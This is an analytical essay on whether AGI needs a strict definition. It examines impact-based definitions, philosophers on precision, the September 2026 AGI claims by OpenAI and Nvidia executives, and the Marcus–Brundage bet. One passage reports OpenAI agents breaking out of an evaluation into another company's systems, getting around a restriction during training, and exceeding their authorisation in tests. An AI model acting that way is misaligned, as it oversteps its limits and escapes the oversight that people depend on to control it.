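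In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Satya Nadella*, the Microsoft CEO called companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%". He reasoned that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, the economy should grow as it did then, and most of the gains should go to the industries that use AI.

The idea of judging AI by its effects is older than either remark. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was deciding whether to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how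 deeply, so he chose a term that could cover a system that lacks many human abilities.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, applied the same thinking to schools on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the model "Proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not show human-level ability across the whole range of real life. But he thinks this may matter little to schools, since a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI.

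Some people who set the term aside still worry about the technology. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that systems smarter than any human would be dangerous "whatever you call this". In the same article, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Altman of playing down the term to avoid regulation. He compares Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Tegmark may be right about Altman's motive, but the argument that a strict definition is unnecessary could still be sound.

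### The four premises

None of these people sets out a complete argument, but their remarks suggest one.

1. A definition of AGI is useful only if it guides a decision.
2. The decisions that matter depend on the impact of AI.
3. People will be able to see that impact without settling what "AGI" means.
4. They will see it in time to act.

If all four are true, nobody needs a strict definition of AGI, because no decision would depend on one. The argument is valid, but it goes further than some of its supporters do. Bauschard, for example, says that schools cannot wait for an agreed definition, but he does not want them to wait for the impact either.

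### How much precision a purpose needs

The first premise has support in philosophy. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He was defending his own work on ethics, a subject in which actions and circumstances vary so much that a writer can give only an outline of the truth. He also says the work's purpose is action, not knowledge.

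Aristotle tells people to look for as much precision as the subject allows, so settling for less is also a mistake. He says it is as foolish to accept merely plausible reasoning from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. Someone tired of debates about AGI could quote him with approval, but applying his advice requires first knowing how much precision the subject allows. The people who propose formal tests believe that it allows quite a lot.

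In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that how precise we need to be depends on our purpose. The instruction "Stand roughly here" can work perfectly well although it draws no boundary. If a photographer says it to a wedding guest, the guest knows where to go without being given coordinates. Wittgenstein also asks whether he is being inexact if he does not give a joiner the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch. He treats "inexact" as a reproach, which makes sense only when the inexactness gets in the way of a goal.

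The joiner does need some figure, though, and a width to the nearest foot would produce a useless table. Wittgenstein allows for this in a passage that the blog post *Wittgenstein on accurate, precise and useful* (2014) reproduces. He says that people can draw a boundary for a special purpose, and that a concept is usable without one, "Except for that special purpose". People could use the pace as a measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres, but two farmers selling land by the pace would have been wise to agree on its length first.

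Karl Popper was the most hostile of the three to definitions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he quotes R. H. S. Crossman, who thought that most futile arguments arise because people attach different vague meanings to the same words, and that discussions would be far more profitable if people defined their terms first (*Popper quote checking*, 2021). Popper disagreed, because every definition uses words that would need definitions of their own, and so on without end. He thought scientists achieve precision by phrasing their claims so that the vagueness of the words makes no difference. A geologist can talk about sand dunes without saying how high a dune must be, and can specify "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high" if the height matters.

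Popper is right that nobody can define every word, but a definition can still be useful if it stops at words that everyone concerned already applies in the same way. His advice to make statements that don't depend on the exact meanings of their terms is harder to use in defence of loose talk about AGI. An engineer follows it by reporting that an agent closed the monthly accounts of forty firms without help, since this is informative whatever "AGI" means. Announcing that "AGI has arrived" goes against it, because listeners cannot tell what that means until they know how the speaker is using "AGI".

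One could also object that people want to know some things for no practical reason. Biologists would like to know whether there was ever life on Mars, and they need some idea of what counts as life even if no decision depends on the answer. Someone might be similarly curious about whether a machine has general intelligence. The defender can accept this and limit the first premise to practical uses. The argument would still cover most people who ask for a strict definition, because they want to check a company's claim, make a forecast or write a rule, all of which guide decisions.

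With that limit, the first premise seems correct. However, the premise is only that precision should suit the purpose, and some purposes require a lot of precision.

### Decisions that come before any impact

The case for the second premise, that the important decisions depend on impact, is strongest where the term "AGI" would direct attention to the wrong systems. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that terms such as "human-level AI" and "AGI" imply that people should worry mainly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Karnofsky gives examples of narrower systems that could matter as much, such as AI that greatly reduces the labour needed for surveillance. A government that could watch everyone with few staff might change a society permanently, and it would not help citizens to know that the software was too narrow to count as AGI.

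But many decisions have to be made before a system has any impact. A company that has just finished training a model must decide whether to release it before the model has done anything in the outside world. Drug regulators are in a similar position when they decide whether to approve a medicine that only trial volunteers have taken, since it has not yet had an effect on public health for them to examine.

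Nadella accepts this when the conversation turns to safety, where he discusses thresholds and guarantees rather than waiting to see what happens to economic growth. Patel asked him what minimum assurance he would want before letting agents do weeks of work inside a large company. Nadella suggested that giving AI a physical body might be one threshold, and that people may want a guarantee that an agent cannot leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

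A defender of the premise can reply that these decisions are still about impact. The company tests its model, and the regulator reads the trial results, only to predict what will happen later. Ability matters as evidence of future effects, and it can be poor evidence. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang recalls predictions that radiologists would lose their jobs once computers could read scans better than people. He says that computers reached that level around 2020 and that the number of radiologists has since grown, because hospitals that read scans faster can treat more patients.

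This reply saves the second premise by changing the meaning of "impact" from actual to expected impact, which casts doubt on the third premise. People might be able to see actual impact, but many decisions cannot wait for it. Those decisions depend on expected impact, which nobody can see and which has to be estimated from tests. People must decide which tests to use and what score is high enough. If "impact" means the same thing throughout the argument, either the second or the third premise is false for any decision that has to come before the effects.

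Moral status is another difficulty for defining AGI by its impact. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as most people believe a dog's do. If an AI system could suffer, its owner would have a reason not to mistreat it from the first day, even if it ran on a single computer and never affected a person. Karnofsky deliberately leaves consciousness and emotions out of his definition. That is sensible for studying effects on society, but the owner could not use his definition to decide how to treat the system.

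A strict definition of AGI would probably not help either, because the owner needs a criterion for suffering. Mice can suffer without being able to do most economically valuable work, and a machine might do that work without feeling anything. So moral status is a counterexample to the claim that all important decisions depend on impact, but it is not a reason to define AGI more strictly.

### An impact test needs a threshold

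According to the third premise, people will be able to see the impact of AI without settling the meaning of "AGI". The studies of productivity and jobs give some reason to doubt this, since people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work and economists disagreed about its cause. Even if everybody had perfect information about the effects, someone would still have to decide how large an effect must be for a system to count as AGI.

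Nadella's benchmark shows the problem. In the same answer as his 10 per cent figure, he mentions 7 per cent, and growth of 5 per cent after inflation in the developed world. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10 per cent annual growth, but takes about fourteen at 5 per cent. He doesn't say how many years the growth has to last. If one year is enough, a strong recovery from a deep recession might qualify.

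Fast growth can also have other causes. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for about three decades from 1980 without advanced AI. The whole world has never grown that fast for long, so a global boom would be more striking, but somebody would still have to show that AI caused it. Nadella's test would then be a definition with a threshold, a period and a rule about causes.

Karnofsky admitted that a comparison with the industrial revolution "leaves a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions.

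- It could do everything that human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that later drives a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

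The year 2016 in the second condition is useful because it keeps Karnofsky's list of jobs fixed, whereas a definition that refers to "most work" shifts as the economy changes. Altman complains that the nature of work keeps changing, and Nadella says much the same about mental work. Nadella argues that once AI sorts a manager's email, the manager will spend the time supervising agents, which will be a new kind of work for AI to learn.

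Large pay differences between countries create another uncertainty. A system that could do the office jobs of rich countries might be able to do the work that earns half of the world's wages long before it could do half of the world's jobs. Karnofsky accepts either measure, so the system would then qualify, perhaps sooner than readers would expect from the phrase "industrial revolution". The first two conditions are also about what AI *could* do, so even this famous impact-based definition is partly capability-based. Karnofsky calls it "far from precise" and notes that AI could satisfy either of his definitions without satisfying the other. Open Philanthropy later published a separate note to explain just how large an impact it had in mind.

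He had a good reason to take the trouble: he was estimating at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and such an estimate means little unless people can later tell whether the event happened. Others want a strict definition of AGI for the same reason. Replacing "Is it AGI?" with "Is the impact large enough?" may give people a better question to argue about, but they still have to decide what "enough" means.

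Supporters of the argument might answer that an enormous impact would far exceed any sensible threshold, so the exact figure would not matter. That is fair for the most extreme cases. If world output doubled every year, economists would not argue about whether 7 or 10 per cent growth was the right benchmark. But people have to make decisions before then, while the effects are still moderate.

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports that Altman suggested AGI may have come and gone without much notice. According to AI Magazine, he also said that if one could take today's ChatGPT back in time, most people would call it AGI. Both remarks fit his view that the word doesn't matter, but they fit much less well with the idea that everyone will know AGI when they see its effects, because they imply that people get used to each advance and raise their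 expectations.

When OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Investors, who lose money when they misjudge an impact, showed no clear view. After Huang also declared that month that AGI had been reached, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave rose by 15 per cent on the next day of trading, while those in his own company, Nvidia, fell by 2 per cent. Fortune suggested that either investors didn't believe him or prices already reflected AGI. The share prices could not show which explanation was right.

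### Huang's billion-dollar company

Huang's earlier claim, from March 2026, shows how much can depend on the details of an impact test. The podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI system that could essentially do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company. He called this definition perhaps "ridiculous". Huang asked whether the company had to be a good one. Fridman said it had to be worth more than a billion dollars, and asked whether such a system was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

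"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman then asked whether he thought an AI could run such a company. Huang called it "possible" and pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but not forever. He imagined an agent that makes a simple app, which a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business.

Huang had accepted Fridman's test, but his example changes it in three ways.

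- Fridman asked about a company that is *worth* a billion dollars. If two billion people pay 50 cents each, the company *takes in* a billion dollars, but it may be worth very little if everyone is about to stop using it.
- Fridman asked about starting, growing and running a successful company. Huang describes a product that becomes popular and then disappears, which leaves out most of what a chief executive does.
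- "We've achieved AGI" sounds like a report of something that has happened. Huang's explanation is only that it could happen, and he does not name a company that an AI has built in this way.

The example also makes it hard to separate ability from luck. Huang says he could not have predicted which simple websites would succeed in the early years of the internet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each app has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a billion-dollar hit. If 100,000 agents each launch one, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63 per cent. The successful agent need not be any more capable than the other 99,999. It is unclear from Fridman's wording whether one success is enough or an agent has to succeed reliably.

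Huang seems to have recognised the difference, since he gave such agents no chance of building Nvidia, which he has run for more than three decades. If Fridman had asked about a company that lasts ten years, Huang would presumably have had to answer differently about the same agents.

Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* reports a more basic complaint from critics, that Huang had moved the goalposts by judging AGI on economic output instead of cognitive ability. This is a little unfair to him, since Fridman had proposed the test and OpenAI's charter also refers to economically valuable work. But the critics were right that the claim would have sounded very different as "an AI could make an app that is briefly popular", which is roughly what Huang went on to defend. Although the impact-based definition he had accepted included a figure, Fridman still had to ask a follow-up question to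 learn what he meant.

### Whether people will see it in time

The fourth premise is that people will see the impact soon enough to act on it. This is plausible for some decisions. If pupils start handing in homework written by AI agents, a teacher can find out in an afternoon whether an agent can do the next assignment, and change the assignment by the following week. The teacher doesn't need a definition of AGI and can easily reverse a bad decision.

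Bauschard is concerned with a slower problem in education. A child who started school at five in September 2026 will be eighteen in 2039. If schools wait until the effects of AI on work are plain to everyone, many pupils will by then have finished an education designed for a different economy. He prefers to ask what kind of intelligence has arrived, what it can reliably do, and which institutions are ready for it. The second question is about capability, and answering it requires testing the system more than once. His argument is therefore a good reason to stop waiting for agreement about AGI, but it supports acting on capabilities before their full impact appears.

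OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best real test of the argument. In July some of the company's agents went beyond the limits of an evaluation and got into another company's systems. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical", and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around a restriction. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

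None of these decisions involved a ruling on whether a system was AGI. The term was unnecessary for making them, as Altman and the others would predict.

The timing of these decisions gives the argument less support. Several of the pauses followed real incidents in which the company's agents had done something they should not have. The company acted soon enough to stop the training, but too late to prevent the incidents. The shelved release is a better example of acting in time, since OpenAI decided before any member of the public had used the model. But it had observed the model's behaviour in tests, not its impact on the world. The August restrictions on Astra also came before its release, and they rested on a written threshold for a dangerous ability. In this small sample of decisions by one company, OpenAI relied on tests when it acted before release, and it acted on events in the outside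 world only after something had gone wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is worth acting on a bad test. Suppose that companies build 100 powerful systems, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous system does $20 billion of damage before its effects become obvious and somebody stops it. A regulator could instead require precautions for every system that scores above some threshold on a test. The precautions cost $1 billion per system and always work, but the test catches only 7 of the 10 dangerous systems and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones.

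| Policy | Cost of precautions | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the impact is obvious | $0 | 10 × $20 billion = $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Act on the imperfect test | 25 × $1 billion = $25 billion | 3 × $20 billion = $60 billion | $85 billion |

More than two-thirds of the systems the regulator flags are harmless, and companies would be partly right to complain about that. But the policy still costs less than half as much as waiting. Even if the threshold is crude or doesn't match any respectable definition of AGI, that isn't enough reason for the regulator to ignore it.

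The result depends heavily on how quickly people notice the harm. Let *h* be the damage, in billions of dollars, that a dangerous system does before anyone notices. Waiting costs 10*h*, and acting on the test costs 25 + 3*h*. The two are equal when *h* is about 3.6. If the effects become obvious before the damage reaches $3.6 billion, the regulator should skip the test because waiting is cheaper. If the effects take longer to show, or if nobody can undo them, the case for a threshold is stronger.

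## How a vague definition lets claims of progress go unchecked

A crude threshold can still be useful, but only if people choose it before they see the results. Companies and researchers had not agreed on one for AGI by September 2026, when executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced its arrival three days apart. A vague definition can keep people from properly checking such announcements, because it lets a speaker choose a meaning after seeing the results, take credit for AGI in a strong sense when the system meets only a weak one, or make a forecast that nobody can grade.

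### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to reporting quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

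Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman also suggested people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Bauschard treats that as a claim about history, since Brockman did not say that Astra had passed a test for AGI. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

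Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious. On 6 September he posted on X that "AGI has arrived". As quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he also wrote that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were used to train Astra and that 400,000 would come online next. Fortune notes that he had deleted an earlier version, which gave the number of chips as 300,000. The number of chips could be wrong, and Huang apparently corrected it, but his statement about AGI was too vague for readers to check.

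The Next Web (2026) called Jensen Huang's claim the most direct statement yet by a chief executive of his standing that a specific model qualifies as AGI, and pointed out that he had not built the model. His company did make the chips, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The head of a cryptocurrency company, by contrast, called him the "most credible referee". Huang had recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

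Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. But he denied that success on the ARC-AGI tests proved AGI, and he expected the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs those tests, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

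Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. R&D World reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman told an interviewer that the AGI he expected was "still going to be jagged", with a minimum level covering almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. A system could reach that level and still fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy, so Walsh and Brockman could both be right even though they seem to contradict each other.

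Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's own definitions of AGI. Besides the charter's wording about economically valuable work, the company has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because she saw no definition or measurement stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason to withhold belief in both Brockman's claim and its denial.

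### Choosing the definition after the result

The first way of avoiding a check takes four steps.

1. Several definitions of AGI are in circulation, and the company has not committed itself to one.
2. The company tests a new system and sees what it does well.
3. Somebody announces AGI, relying on whichever definition fits those results.
4. Listeners give the announcement as much weight as if the speaker had named that definition before the tests.

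It is a mistake to let a company choose its definition of AGI after seeing a system's results, because this makes it much more likely that the company can claim success. Suppose there are five definitions and a new system has a 30 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others. A company that has to name one definition in advance has a 30 per cent chance of being able to announce AGI. A company that can choose afterwards needs to meet only one of the five, and its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

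If a system always meets either all five definitions or none, freedom to choose among them leaves the chance at 30 per cent. Real definitions fall between the two extremes, because they measure different things but a more capable system tends to do better by all of them. If we consider the two extremes equally likely, the chance is 57 per cent, nearly double what it should be. This can happen without dishonesty, since a researcher may sincerely feel that the test the system has just passed was the important one all along.

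Astra's results left plenty of room for choice. These are some of the scores that OpenAI reported, as the AGI Society lists them.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 57.9 |
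| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2 |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows of several steps | 41.4 |

Nobody had agreed in advance which of these tests bore on AGI or what the pass mark was. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, Astra passes five of the six; with 60 per cent, it passes two; and with 90 per cent, only one. Even the score varied on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test Brockman emphasised, where Astra got 62.7 per cent with one version of the harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

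To its credit, OpenAI published Astra's low scores along with the high ones. But OpenAI adopted its charter's definition of AGI years before Astra, and the launch materials did not show that Astra met it. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that they also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is the closest of the company's tests to the charter's wording. The omission proves little about Astra, since GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs, and even a high score would not have shown that Astra met the definition. Still, OpenAI announced an "AGI era" without reporting on the one standard it had already set itself.

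The AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so on 10 September it published a table comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, a "coffee test" for robots, an employment test and several modern benchmarks.

This established Astra's scores on the tests it had been given, but little more, for three reasons. First, nobody had tried Astra on many of the other tests, and for two of the oldest, including the imitation game, the table had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Second, some of the most striking evidence came from a different system. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, but an unreleased and more capable model had produced it, and Astra had formalised and verified the proof.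 Third, as the Society itself stresses, there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so a reader who knew every score would still have to decide which tests counted.

Aguilera Briones examined the same problem in June 2026 using a hypothetical claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. He wrote the claim to capture a kind of argument common between 2023 and 2025. He then sorted definitions of AGI into five families, based on what counts as an achievement, and asked whether the claim would hold under each family.

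| Family of definitions | Does it certify the claim? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Superior performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | The systems beat the adult on those tasks |
| Economic substitution | Undecided | It needs evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of ability (Google DeepMind) | No | The systems ranked as "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Psychological profile | No | The systems had severe weaknesses, such as in storing long-term memories |
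| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of puzzles that people find easy |

The claim passed only the first family's test, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones also graded each family on five criteria, such as whether competent people could agree on the outcome of its test and whether its rule keeps the same meaning over time. No family got top marks on all five.

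One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring in this exercise, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would score it the same way. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems do far better on some of these tests, so more families might certify the claim today. The choice of definition can decide the result until a system is good enough at everything to satisfy all five.

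Because the choice matters so much, Aguilera Briones adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. He does not think a financial interest makes a verdict false, but he compares such a verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would be right to distrust even if the engineering were sound. Huang's claim does badly in this audit because he had an interest in the answer, he certified it himself, and there was no definition for anyone else to examine.

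### Meeting a weak sense and taking credit for a strong one

Suppose a shop sells a "waterproof" coat that keeps out only a light shower. Customers assume it will keep them dry in a storm, and when one comes back soaked, the shopkeeper says the coat is waterproof because it keeps out a shower. He can defend every sale because he uses the strong sense of the word to advertise and the weak sense to answer complaints. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a kind of castle whose owner lives in the courtyard and retreats to the tower when attacked.

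"AGI" can mean a machine that matches people at practically everything or one that transforms the economy, but it is also used in a weaker sense for a system that is very good at a lot of computer tasks. A company can show that its system meets the weak sense and announce "AGI" without saying which sense it means. Investors and journalists may then react to the strong sense, and if someone objects, the company can point out that the term is fuzzy.

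Brockman's briefing partly fits the pattern. "Welcome to the AGI era" carries the prestige of AGI in the strong sense, but no one could show that Astra had failed to meet a "spiritual concept." He did bring up the term's fuzziness before making his claim, though. Huang had done something similar in March, when he told a podcaster that AGI had been achieved and then defended only the idea of a briefly popular app. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, set that claim beside recent research papers that concluded AGI had not been achieved.

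In the imaginary claim that Aguilera Briones tested, the phrase "outperforms a well-educated adult" can have two senses. The comparison with an adult makes it sound demanding. The psychological definition uses the same comparison, but requires a system to match the adult across the whole range of mental abilities, including memory. The claim is only that the system does better than the adult on many separate tasks. Aguilera Briones concludes that the claim is persuasive partly because it names a demanding standard without applying it.

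Other critics say the field has weakened the term over many years. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in response to an early 2026 essay in *Nature* that said AGI was already here. They argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people have since redefined it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standards.

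The critics are right that the newer definitions measure something different. But the original definitions had no pass mark, so it is hard to say whether a system meets them. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, which Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite, gives no score at which general intelligence begins. If the older definitions never specified how much flexibility was enough, a defender of the *Nature* essay can reply that current systems have enough of it. That makes it harder for the critics to show that the newer definitions lowered the standard.

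### Forecasts that nobody can grade

The standard way to grade a forecast is to compare its probability with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the two, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives by then, the score is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64.

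A forecast about AGI can be scored only if someone decides whether AGI has arrived. If half the experts think a system in 2030 is AGI and half do not, the forecaster can claim a score of 0.04 and a critic can insist on 0.64. The main reason to score forecasts is to learn who is good at predicting AI, and nobody could learn that even from many forecasts like this one.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Astra, counts three different answers from OpenAI within ten days on whether it had reached AGI. About a week before the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI and predicted that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI. At around the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had come 80 per cent of the way. Then Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Earlier in the year,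 he had put the figure at 70 to 80 per cent.

Chen's 80 per cent is much less informative than a marathon runner's, because outsiders don't know what he would count as the finish or how he measures the distance. A runner who has covered 80 per cent of the course has 8.4 kilometres to go, and everyone agrees on where the finish is.

Altman's forecast has a date, but Altman himself would judge whether it came true, because it depends on his willingness to use a certain word about a system that outsiders cannot inspect. Brockman's earlier forecast is easier to test. He expected AI to be capable, within a couple of years, of almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. People could argue over "almost any", but they could also list such tasks and test AI on them.

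Wording affects forecasts even when it is chosen carefully. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about two closely related events. "High-level machine intelligence" happens when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" happens when machines can do the same for every occupation. Aguilera Briones gives the median forecast dates as 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

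An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers as a group expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. Perhaps "task" made them think of short, well-defined pieces of work, and "occupation" made them think of a whole career with its responsibilities.

The survey shows how much an apparently small change of wording can shift a forecast, but it isn't direct evidence about vagueness, because neither wording is especially vague. Someone can quote 2047 to make AGI sound close or 2116 to make it sound distant, and attribute either date to experts in the same survey. When a forecast mentions only "AGI", readers have to guess which of these events, or which of many others, the forecaster meant.

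### How vagueness protects denial

Sceptics, like companies, can choose a definition after seeing the results. In the example of five independent definitions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being met, a sceptic has a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one that the system fails. There is also an 83 per cent chance that the system meets some of the definitions and fails others, in which case an enthusiast and a sceptic can each cite a definition that supports their view of the same results.

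Researchers have complained for decades about the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The usual example is chess, which people long considered a test of intellect. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves. People also came to see speech recognition and reading printed text as ordinary engineering once machines could do them. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with joking that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called the pattern an "odd paradox" because solved problems stop counting as AI, which leaves the field with only its unsolved ones.

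A person who reasons like this can never be proven wrong about AGI, because whatever a system achieves, they can decide afterward that it didn't require general intelligence.

However, changing one's mind about a test is sometimes reasonable. Deep Blue showed that chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test. It is fair for a sceptic to change the standard for future claims, but not to use the change to dismiss a result that is already in. As one of his criteria, Aguilera Briones marks a definition down if somebody can alter its threshold after seeing the results. Sceptics can avoid the suspicion that they are doing this by saying beforehand which result would persuade them.

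Walsh's remark about eight-year-olds sets no limit on how long people may search for a trivial failure, and with enough searching they would probably find one in any system or any human adult.

Huxiu's commentary argues that the disagreement over Astra is evidence that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would end if a system had crossed the threshold. That would be a good argument if everyone used the same threshold. When people use different ones, they can keep disagreeing however capable a system becomes, and by the commentary's reasoning, sceptics could prevent any system from counting as AGI just by continuing to object.

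Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to develop the psychological definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus referred to a different list of ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks are more like superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus had agreed to the ten tasks in December 2024, before that definition appeared and long before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But with two published standards, he can still choose between them after seeing a system's results.

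### A bet with terms fixed in advance

The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed on the terms on 30 December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. They expected an ordinary adult to be able to do the first four tasks and an expert to be able to do the next two. The last four are near the limit of what the most able people can do.

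- Follow a new film, knowing when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
- Do much the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
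- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At face value, these odds suit Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91 per cent (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their money whatever happens, so the bet really decides who picks the charities.

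They also anticipated some ways the loser might dispute the result. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but moderate tailoring to each task is allowed, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, provided that the judges think it feasible. When a mathematician raised concerns about the task on proofs, the two men narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, all of which a system must translate.

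"Pulitzer-caliber" is an inexact standard, and two readers could easily disagree about whether a book meets it. The bet can still produce a verdict, because a panel acceptable to both men will decide and neither can change the list after seeing how a model does. Agreeing on the terms and judges beforehand matters much more here than making the terms exact.

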